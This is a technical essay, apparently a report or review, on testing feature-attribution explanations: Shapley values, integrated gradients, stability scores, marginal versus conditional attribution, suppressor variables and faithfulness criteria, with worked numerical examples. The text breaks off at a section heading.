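# Testing whether feature-attribution explanations reflect the model or the data

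## Feature attributions and the scores used to test them

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to that output. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a high risk, for example, the attribution might assign most of the rating to a missed payment, a little to income and none to the postcode. Engineers use attributions to look for faults in a model, scientists use them to look for patterns in data, and regulators see them as one way to audit automated decisions. Attribution methods belong to explainable AI, a field concerned mostly with models whose workings are too complicated for a person to understand by inspecting them, such as deep neural networks.

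Attributions are hard to check because, for most real models, nobody knows the true role of each feature. Researchers instead measure properties that a good explanation ought to have. A common choice is stability, which means that the explanation should stay much the same when the input, the time step or the trained model changes a little. But explanations can be stable for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning. The data may change slowly, the features may be correlated, the model's output may be nearly flat around the input, or the explanation method may ignore the model altogether.

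### Four attributions of one function

Let $f$ be a model that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a single number, such as a forecast or the score for one class. An explainer is a procedure that takes $f$ and $x$ and returns the attribution, a vector $E(x)$ with one entry per feature. The function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2\, x_2$$

at the input $x = (2, 3)$, where $f(x) = 12$, is enough to show how the main explainers work and how far apart their answers can be.

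The simplest explainer returns the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Here the partial derivatives are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$, so the gradient is $(12, 4)$. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, which gives $(24, 12)$. These add up to 36, three times the output, because the method applies the slope at $x$ all the way back to zero even though the function is curved.

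Integrated gradients deals with the curvature by adding up the slope along the way. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", and the explainer follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

With the baseline $(0,0)$, the derivatives along the line are $12\alpha^2$ and $4\alpha^2$. Integrating them and multiplying by 2 and 3 gives $(8, 4)$. The entries now add up to 12, the difference between the outputs at $x$ and at the baseline. With this method, the entries always add up to that difference.

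The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and some rule fills in the rest. Feature $i$ receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

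where $N$ is the set of all features. If absent features take the value zero, neither feature of the example achieves anything alone, since the product is zero until both are present. Whichever arrives second brings the full 12, and each comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley value is $(6, 6)$.

| Explainer | Attribution at $(2,3)$ | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(12, 4)$ | 16 | effect of a tiny change in each feature |
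| Gradient × input | $(24, 12)$ | 36 | that effect, extended in a straight line to zero |
| Integrated gradients | $(8, 4)$ | 12 | effect accumulated on the way from the baseline |
| Shapley value | $(6, 6)$ | 12 | average effect of switching each feature on |

These are all correct answers to different questions. Changing the baseline also changes the question. With the baseline $(2, 0)$ instead of $(0,0)$, both integrated gradients and the Shapley value give $(0, 12)$, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

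Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of features, or more than a million subsets for 20 features, so practical explainers rely on sampling. LIME generates randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP family, works similarly but uses weights chosen so that the fitted coefficients approximate Shapley values.

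### Measuring stability

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that the same property was called "robustness" in one paper, "stability" in another and occasionally "fidelity" in a third. In this report, "stability" means how little an explanation changes after a specified small change to the input, time step, model or random seed.

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made an early and influential case that an explanation valid at a point should remain roughly constant around it, since otherwise a person cannot apply it even to nearly identical cases. They then showed that existing methods did badly by this standard. In one test, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that the two versions looked alike. An image classifier recognised the breed in both, with probabilities of 0.7308 and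 0.7307, but the two gradient maps were very different.

To put a number on this they used the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, among inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x) - E(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

A search algorithm looks for the $y$ that gives the maximum. When small continuous changes make no sense, as with categorical data, one can instead take the maximum over the neighbours of $x$ in a test set.

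Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation anywhere within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r} \|E(y) - E(x)\| .$$

It can never exceed $r$ times the Lipschitz estimate over the same neighbourhood. Its advantage is practical. The gradient of a common type of neural network jumps from one value to another at certain boundaries, and near a jump the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions themselves are bounded. (Later variants replace the distance between inputs with the change in the model's output or internal state, as *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) recounts.)

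Other measures compare two attributions $a$ and $b$ directly. Cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Spearman's rank correlation looks only at the order of the features. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the ranks of feature $i$ in the two attributions, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)} .$$

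Top-$k$ overlap is coarser still and asks how many of the $k$ highest-scoring features the two lists share.

Much recent work turns distances into a score between 0 and 1. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, give the general form. Let $\tau$ be a small random change and $\mathrm{dist}$ any measure of distance between explanations. The drift is the average distance between the explanation before and after the change, and the score falls as drift rises:

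$$\Delta(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\tau}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(E(x), E(\tau(x))\big), \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)} .$$

A score of 1 means that every distance is zero. *MESD* (2026), on the fairness of explanations across subgroups, contains a similar formula that converts each distance to a score before averaging. For distances of 0 and 2, the general form, which averages the distances first, gives $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, while the *MESD* version gives $(1 + 1/3)/2 \approx 0.67$. Because $1/(1+u)$ is a convex function, the *MESD* version never gives a lower result than the general form.

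The measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of explanations. For $f = x_1^2x_2$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients always gives the first feature two thirds of the output and the second feature one third. Moving the input from $(2, 3)$ to $(2.1, 3)$ changes the attribution from $(8, 4)$ to $(8.82, 4.41)$. Cosine similarity and rank correlation are both exactly 1, but the distance between the two attributions is 0.92, so the ratio inside the Lipschitz estimate is 9.2 and a drift score for this one change is 0.52. If the model's output were expressed in hundreds, the distance would shrink to 0.0092 and the drift score would rise to 0.99, even though the model would use its features in the same way.

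Real models show a milder version of this. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) studied systems that detect intrusions into networks of connected devices. The attributions for a tree-based model had a cosine similarity of 0.997 under small perturbations, but their median top-5 overlap was only 0.67 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. A value of 0.67 corresponds to one of the top five features being replaced.

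A score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance, the scale and the size of the change used to compute it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, sorted the evaluation metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups and found that few metrics came with a clear threshold for a good explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already declined to name an ideal value for their metric and used it only to compare explainers.

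### What the tester changes

The formulas leave open what is to change between one explanation and the next, and there are four common choices.

In the oldest kind of test, the tester adds a little random noise to the input $x$, or swaps a few words for synonyms, and runs the attribution method on the changed input.

For data that arrive in sequence, such as brain recordings or electricity demand, the tester can compare the explanations of neighbouring time steps. Sengupta and colleagues average the distance over a series of $T$ steps:

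$$\text{score} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathrm{dist}\big(E(x_t), E(x_{t+1})\big)\right)^{-1}.$$

Nobody adds noise in this version. The series itself determines how much the input changes from one step to the next.

A third option keeps the input and changes the trained model, by retraining from a different random initialization, taking a later checkpoint of the same training run, or using another architecture. Researchers disagree about whether the explanations should match in that case. Dembinsky and colleagues leave this out of their list of requirements, arguing that two models can make the same predictions in different ways.

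Finally, the tester can hold the input and the model fixed and change only the explainer's random seed. This matters for every method that samples. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), repeated estimates of Shapley values for a language task had an average rank correlation of 0.16 when each run used 25 to 200 altered inputs. Larger samples made the rankings more stable, but the time per explanation rose from one second to two minutes. This instability comes entirely from the explainer, and it will also lower any score that compares explanations across inputs, time steps or models.

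### From a high score to a claim about the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the behaviour of the model it explains, although researchers disagree about which inputs that behaviour should cover. It differs from plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. To separate the two, Yeh and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and arranged the training data so that one of the classifiers relied only on the caption. A heatmap centred on the bird would look sensible to almost anyone, but it would misrepresent that classifier. If a heatmap looks odd, a person cannot tell from the picture whether the model or the explainer is at fault.

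Stability, a third property, is much easier to measure because it requires neither human judges nor knowledge of how the model works. But a faithful explanation may not have to be stable. If a model's behaviour changes sharply between two similar inputs, an accurate explanation should change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this problem themselves and thought that whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every erratic influence on the output, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon would rather see only the features that the model uses consistently.

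Papers often draw conclusions about a model directly from the stability of its explanations. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes SHAP values for sentences and film reviews with the same sentiment label, then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. It interprets a high average as a sign that the model is "reliably following the same reasoning" on similar inputs. But two positive reviews may share almost no words, so calling them similar is generous, and the paper itself describes the score as a proxy that also picks up noise from the explainer. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses a score that measures agreement between different models, and advises that an explanation scoring above 0.7 "can be reported with confidence".

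Sengupta and colleagues are more careful. They call stability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and say that their index does not replace tests of faithfulness. But they also introduce the index as a measure of "how consistently explanations reflect model behavior", and a reader who remembers only that phrase will take a high value as evidence about the model.

A high stability score does not by itself show that an explanation reflects the model. If an explainer is faithful and the model treats similar inputs in similar ways, the explanations will be stable. Inferring faithfulness from stability requires the further premise that the model's learned function is what kept the explanations alike. The stability formulas above cannot establish this premise, because they compare attributions only with each other, not with the outputs of $f$.

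## Being true to the model and being true to the data

Some attributions depend on the data by definition, even when the explainer makes no errors. The Shapley value is the clearest case, because it depends on the rule that fills in absent features. The marginal Shapley value uses values drawn without regard to the features that are present. The conditional Shapley value draws them only from cases that match the present features. If $x_S$ stands for the present features, $\bar S$ for the absent ones and capital letters for random draws from the data, the rules are

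$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Many papers call these rules interventional and observational, or off-manifold and on-manifold, where the manifold is the region of input space that contains real data. Sarpong and Commey point out that the rules agree only when the features are independent.

### Two answers for one model

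Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second feature, and the input is $(1, 1)$. The average output is 0 and the output for this input is 1, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the features.

| Features present | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
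| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ is present alone. Under the marginal rule, the explainer then draws $x_1$ from its whole distribution, which averages 0. Under the conditional rule, it draws $x_1$ from cases where $x_2 = 1$, and for normal features with this correlation those average 0.8. Each Shapley value is the mean of a feature's contributions in the two possible orders of arrival:

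$$\text{marginal:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0,$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.4 .$$

The marginal value measures how the output changes when someone sets one input of the model and leaves the others to vary as usual. Setting $x_2$ does not change this model's output, so $x_2$ gets 0. The conditional value measures how much knowing a feature helps a person guess the output. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ should raise a person's guess from 0 to 0.8 if they don't know $x_1$, but it doesn't help if they already know $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4.

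If we replace the model with $f = x_2$ and keep the data, the marginal values change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, while the conditional values change only from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$. If we instead keep the original model and remove the correlation, the marginal values do not change and the conditional values become $(1, 0)$. With a correlation of 1, the conditional values are $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both models, so we cannot use them to tell which feature the model uses. Marginal values also depend partly on the data. For a linear model, each one equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, and the average comes from the data.

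### The case for the marginal value

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the marginal value by distinguishing real features from the numbers entered into the program. Real features may influence each other in complicated ways, but the only causal fact the explainer needs is that the program's inputs cause its output. To find the effect of an input, one sets its value and lets the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. This is an intervention in Judea Pearl's causal theory, and the expected output is $v_{\text{marg}}$.

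A separate question is what would happen if someone changed the real feature. Causal Shapley values fill in the absent features according to how the present ones would affect them in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that these values equal the marginal ones if a hidden common cause produces the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_2$ instead pushes $x_1$ up, raising $x_2$ would raise the output through $x_1$, and an attribution of 0.4 to $x_2$ would be justified. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which case holds.

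Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, and marginal values came much closer to the true contributions than conditional values did. This is weak evidence, because they defined the true contribution as the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

A related argument comes from Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They require that a feature which can never change the model's output get an attribution of zero, a condition called the Dummy axiom. Conditional values violate it, as the 0.4 above illustrates. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about a fairness audit in which the developers have kept a sensitive feature out of the model and the explanation gives it a large score anyway. They found the same thing in practice: a linear model of diabetes progression used only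 three of its ten features, and the conditional values credited the other seven as well. (Shapley values can keep a weaker form of the axiom, which *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) states: a feature must get zero if neither the model nor the density of the data depends on it.)

They also found that estimating the conditional rule from the raw training data can give every feature the same score. This happens when each feature value of the input occurs only once in the data. Once one feature is known, the only matching case is the input itself, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders makes the scores equal. In the diabetes data, a tiny amount of added noise was enough to cause this. The resulting explanations would look perfectly stable by cosine similarity for any two inputs with above-average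 outputs, whatever the model had learned. The problem is in the estimate, since the conditional values are unequal, $(0.6, 0.4)$, in the worked example, where the distribution is known.

Sundararajan and Najmi's own method, Baseline Shapley, sets absent features to their values in one chosen baseline input, as in the $(6, 6)$ attribution of the previous section. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies Dummy, linearity, symmetry and two further axioms on scale and monotonicity.

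### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal Shapley values depend on inputs that could never occur. The explainer computes these values by combining some features of one case with the remaining features of another. With images of handwritten digits, the combined image doesn't look like any digit, and training hasn't constrained how the model behaves on it.

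The worked example is harmless in this respect because its model is linear. Suppose the model still returns $x_1$, but adds 10 whenever $x_2 - x_1 > 2$. With a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one real input in a thousand meets that condition. But splicing ignores the correlation, and when $x_2$ is fixed at 1, about 16% of the spliced inputs meet it. The conditional values at $(1,1)$ barely change, to $(0.59, 0.40)$. The marginal values change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.21, 0.78)$, so most of the credit now goes to $x_2$, which makes no difference on nearly all real data.

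Frye and colleagues report a comparable failure in outlier detection. They generated points with 20 features that all clustered around the same value, except that in 1% of points the first five features clustered around the opposite value. A detector separated these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should score those five features highest, but the marginal values failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the noise was lowest and in two thirds when it was highest. The splicing had created outliers of its own, which distorted the comparison. The conditional values did far better.

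In their other main experiment, on hidden bias, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, yet the marginal value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. Since the other features carry information about sex, a network can stop using the sex column and still treat men and women much as before.

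Correlations in the data can also hide a feature that the model uses. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) describes a hypothetical credit model that gives everyone in an ethnic group a low score, in a population where most of that group have low incomes. An explainer that imitates the model using income alone will look accurate, and its explanation will suggest that the model is unbiased. Sampling only realistic cases makes this worse, because high-income members of the group, whose scores would expose the bias, are rare. An auditor needs marginal values to find out whether the model uses a feature, and conditional values to find out whether its outputs carry information about an attribute such as sex.

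Janzing and colleagues' distinction between features and inputs answers part of the objection about impossible inputs. The program accepts any combination of numbers, whether or not a person with those characteristics could exist, so the marginal value is well defined and describes the function correctly. That does not guarantee that the comparisons are relevant. The jump in the modified example matters if a faulty sensor or an attacker could supply mismatched values, but it is a distraction for a user who will only ever meet ordinary cases. Conditional values avoid this problem, but for realistic data the explainer must learn the conditional distributions, or the value function itself, with a second model, and any errors in that model end up in the explanation.

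Conditional values are also limited in what they can reveal about a model. Frye and colleagues show that as a classifier approaches the true probabilities of the labels, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ approaches $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the present features. This limit doesn't depend on the model, so the conditional values for a very accurate classifier describe almost only the data, and any other equally accurate classifier would receive nearly the same values.

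### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. In their first case, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. To lower each applicant's predicted risk, they then set the applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal values. Conditional values sometimes gave high ranks to features that the model did not use, so changing them had no effect. Chen and colleagues explain that this result is close to guaranteed for a linear model, since a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting it to its average.

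In their second case, the model is only a tool for studying biology. They took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When the Lasso kept the wrong gene, the true gene's marginal value was zero. The conditional values spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40.

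The same paper contains an alternative that may be more useful in practice. An Elastic Net, a linear model that shares its weights among correlated features, recovered the genes about as well with ordinary marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, against six hours for the conditional calculation. So a scientist can be true to the data by choosing a different model and explaining that model faithfully. (Retrained models often disagree over correlated features, which is one reason not to read biology off a single Lasso.)

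Chen and colleagues' advice is sound within limits, and they add that most users of explanations want to know about the model. But the advice depends on agreement about what being true to the model, or to the data, would require, and suppressor variables show that people disagree about this.

### A feature the model needs but the target does not

Let the target $y$ equal a signal $z$, which is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. An instrument measures the signal with an added disturbance $d$, and a second instrument measures the disturbance alone:

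$$y = z, \qquad x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z .$$

The model is perfect, and it requires both features. But $x_2$ is independent of $y$, so it can't predict $y$ on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will take age into account.

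Most explainers give $x_2$ nonzero credit, and switching between marginal and conditional Shapley values does not remove it. Suppose $d$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and consider a case with $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, so the input is $(3, 2)$ and the output is 1. The marginal Shapley values are $(3, -2)$. For the conditional values, knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 0, while knowing only $x_1 = 3$ raises it to $\tanh(3/4) \approx 0.64$. Adding $x_2$ to $x_1$ supplies the remaining 0.36. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional values of about $(0.82, 0.18)$.

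Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived this result for a more general version of the example and found the same for gradients, integrated gradients and LIME. A suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature. Popular tests of explanations also reward explainers for crediting a suppressor. Deleting $x_2$ here raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 4, so an explainer that called $x_2$ important appears to have been right.

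Haufe and colleagues regard it as an error. They hold that an attribution should have the statistical association property: if it marks a feature as important, that feature must be statistically associated with the target,

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp y .$$

The idea goes back to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which describes the definition as "purely data-driven". Haufe and colleagues defend it by citing how people use explanations. A doctor who sees age marked as important may reject a good model, or conclude that age affects the disease. A scientist may follow up a gene that has nothing to do with the outcome. In hiring, a high score for a protected attribute could mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing the attribute's influence from another feature, and an auditor cannot tell which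 from the score alone.

The reply is that crediting $x_2$ is faithful to the model. Potyka and colleagues call a score faithful if its sign matches the direction the output moves when the feature increases, and its size reflects how far the output moves. If $x_2$ rises by 1 while $x_1$ stays fixed, the output of $f$ falls by 1, so the faithful score is $-1$. A score of zero for $x_2$ would describe a different model, one that makes mistakes whenever the disturbance is large. Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs this information.

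Both sides are right, but about different changes. Editing $x_2$ in the program changes the output, but when the real disturbance changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise or fall together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues mean a change in the real disturbance when they say that the model is invariant to $x_2$, and they conclude that the notion of a model "using a feature" is in doubt.

No explainer that uses only $f$ could satisfy their property. The function $x_1 - x_2$ could equally model a company's profit from its revenue and costs, where $x_2$ is associated with the target, and the explainer would have to return the same attribution in both cases. Wilming and colleagues did find methods that give the suppressor zero, and all of them use the data. One of these, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which for $x_2$ is the covariance of $d$ and $z$,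 or 0. I think the credit given to $x_2$ is a correct statement about the function, but readers easily mistake it for a statement about the world.

### What "faithful" leaves open

Even someone who cares only about the model must decide what an attribution means. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the usual definition of faithfulness, as accuracy about the model's behaviour, is incomplete. An attribution can be accurate only if it is read as a definite claim, and it does not specify which one. For example, three highlighted words in a film review could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it.

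To make the choices visible, they write tests of faithfulness in a common form. Let $e$ be the explanation and $s$ the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of the predicted class. Then

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ the tester makes. Each comparison pairs $x$ with an altered input $x'$. The rule $\ell$ grades the model's response to one comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades into a single number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form. Three of them are enough to show the problem.

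Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, treats the attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of how the score will change. The tester subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the predicted change with the actual one:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both from DeYoung and colleagues, apply to a set $R$ of selected features, such as the two with the highest attributions. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when the tester keeps only $R$, and comprehensiveness is the fall when the tester removes $R$:

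$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful explanation should have low infidelity, low sufficiency (despite the name) and high comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four on/off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each as $R$ and switching off one feature at a time to compute infidelity.

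| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one test. The attribution $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ predicts every single-feature change exactly, but it does worst on sufficiency because features 1 and 2 raise the score very little without the others. The model is an ordinary one, since switching a feature on never lowers its score. All the numbers are exact, so better measurement would not resolve the disagreement.

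Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria share one concept of faithfulness and fill in its details differently. This conclusion depends partly on the scope of their framework, which includes only tests based on the model's scores. The framework excludes tests that retrain the model. It also excludes the view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation, which is a more basic disagreement than one about details.

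The framework still helps to sort out the earlier disputes. The dispute over impossible inputs is about $\nu$, or which altered inputs should count. The dispute over suppressors is about what an attribution should be checked against. Haufe and colleagues check it against the target $y$, whereas every criterion here checks it against the model's scores. Their property is therefore not a version of faithfulness, though it may be reasonable to demand it of an explanation.

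### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues suggest settling the open choices according to the explanation's purpose, and they try this on a case with legal consequences. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their method groups related features into factors, uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among these factors, and reports those with the largest shares.

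The notice has to explain why the lender refused this person when it approved others, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Both aims favour using an applicant who only just qualified as the reference. The official interpretation of the regulation also supports this choice, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

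The setting is less helpful when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

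Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve the problem in this example, but it would fail when a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear in the notice.

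## Why a stable explanation need not describe the model

Whichever claim an attribution makes about a model, a stability score supports that claim only through an argument, which usually runs like this:

1. A faithful explainer gives similar explanations for similar inputs.
2. This explainer gives similar explanations for similar inputs.
3. Therefore this explainer is faithful.

*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) includes stability among its criteria for faithfulness. A high stability score shows that an explanation meets this criterion, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives steady readings in a room at a steady temperature, just as a working one does.

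Stability can be evidence of faithfulness without proving it, but the evidence is weak if unfaithful explainers are often stable too. Suppose that 90% of faithful explainers and 80% of unfaithful ones score above some stability cut-off. Someone who thought an explainer was 50% likely to be faithful should raise that to only 53% when it passes. Nobody knows the real percentages, but it is easy to construct unfaithful explainers that pass and faithful ones that fail.

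### Perfect scores without the model

The simplest unfaithful explainer returns the same vector for every input. Its drift is zero, its drift score is 1, and its max-sensitivity is 0, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation does this well on their own measure, and call it "vacuous". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a version that gives each of $P$ features the score $1/P$, and notes that it satisfies any set of axioms that does not require faithfulness.

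An explainer that gives every feature the same score would make most readers suspicious. One that draws a single set of random numbers and returns it as the scores for every input is harder to spot, because it ranks some features clearly above others. The cosine similarity and rank correlation between any two of its explanations are exactly 1.

A third explainer stores one template per label. In sentiment analysis, it would return one vector for all positive reviews and another for all negative reviews. It would pass a check that the two classes get different explanations, but those explanations contain nothing about how the model reached its answer.

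Sakib and colleagues compute an Explanation Stability Score, the average cosine similarity between explanations of inputs with the same label. The template scores a perfect 1 if the labels that define the pairs also select the templates, because both explanations in every pair are then the same vector. The SHAP explanations they tested for three language models scored between 0.005 and 0.22. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered the score for one of the models, BERT, from 0.110 to 0.095 on the test sentences, whereas the template would still score 1 as long as the labels stayed the same.

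Sakib and colleagues caution about noise from the explainer, which makes explanations differ and so can make the score too low. The template shows that the score can also be far too high.

Their results may show the same problem. On the test sentences, RoBERTa had the highest stability of the three models, 0.20 against 0.11 for BERT, but the lowest fidelity, 0.0025 against 0.0199. Fidelity here is the average fall in the model's confidence after masking the five words with the largest SHAP values, so masking the words SHAP rated most important barely changed RoBERTa's confidence. The evidence is weak. Fidelity was very low for all three models, and Sakib and colleagues suspect a numerical problem. The paper also describes the measure elsewhere as a correlation.

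A stable explanation can be wrong even when the explainer is not contrived. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, and by "robust" they mean more than resistance to a little noise. But they also describe a realistic case in which stability cannot show which of two explanations is right. A translation model renders "the doctor" into Spanish in the masculine, and one of its neurons controls that choice. In the toy training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so "the neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" fit every example equally well, and both remain stable for similar inputs. Only the first reading implies that the model is biased. Telling them apart requires an input that breaks the coincidence, such as a male nurse. Lee and colleagues therefore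 call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient for acting on an interpretation.

### Raising the score after the explanation is finished

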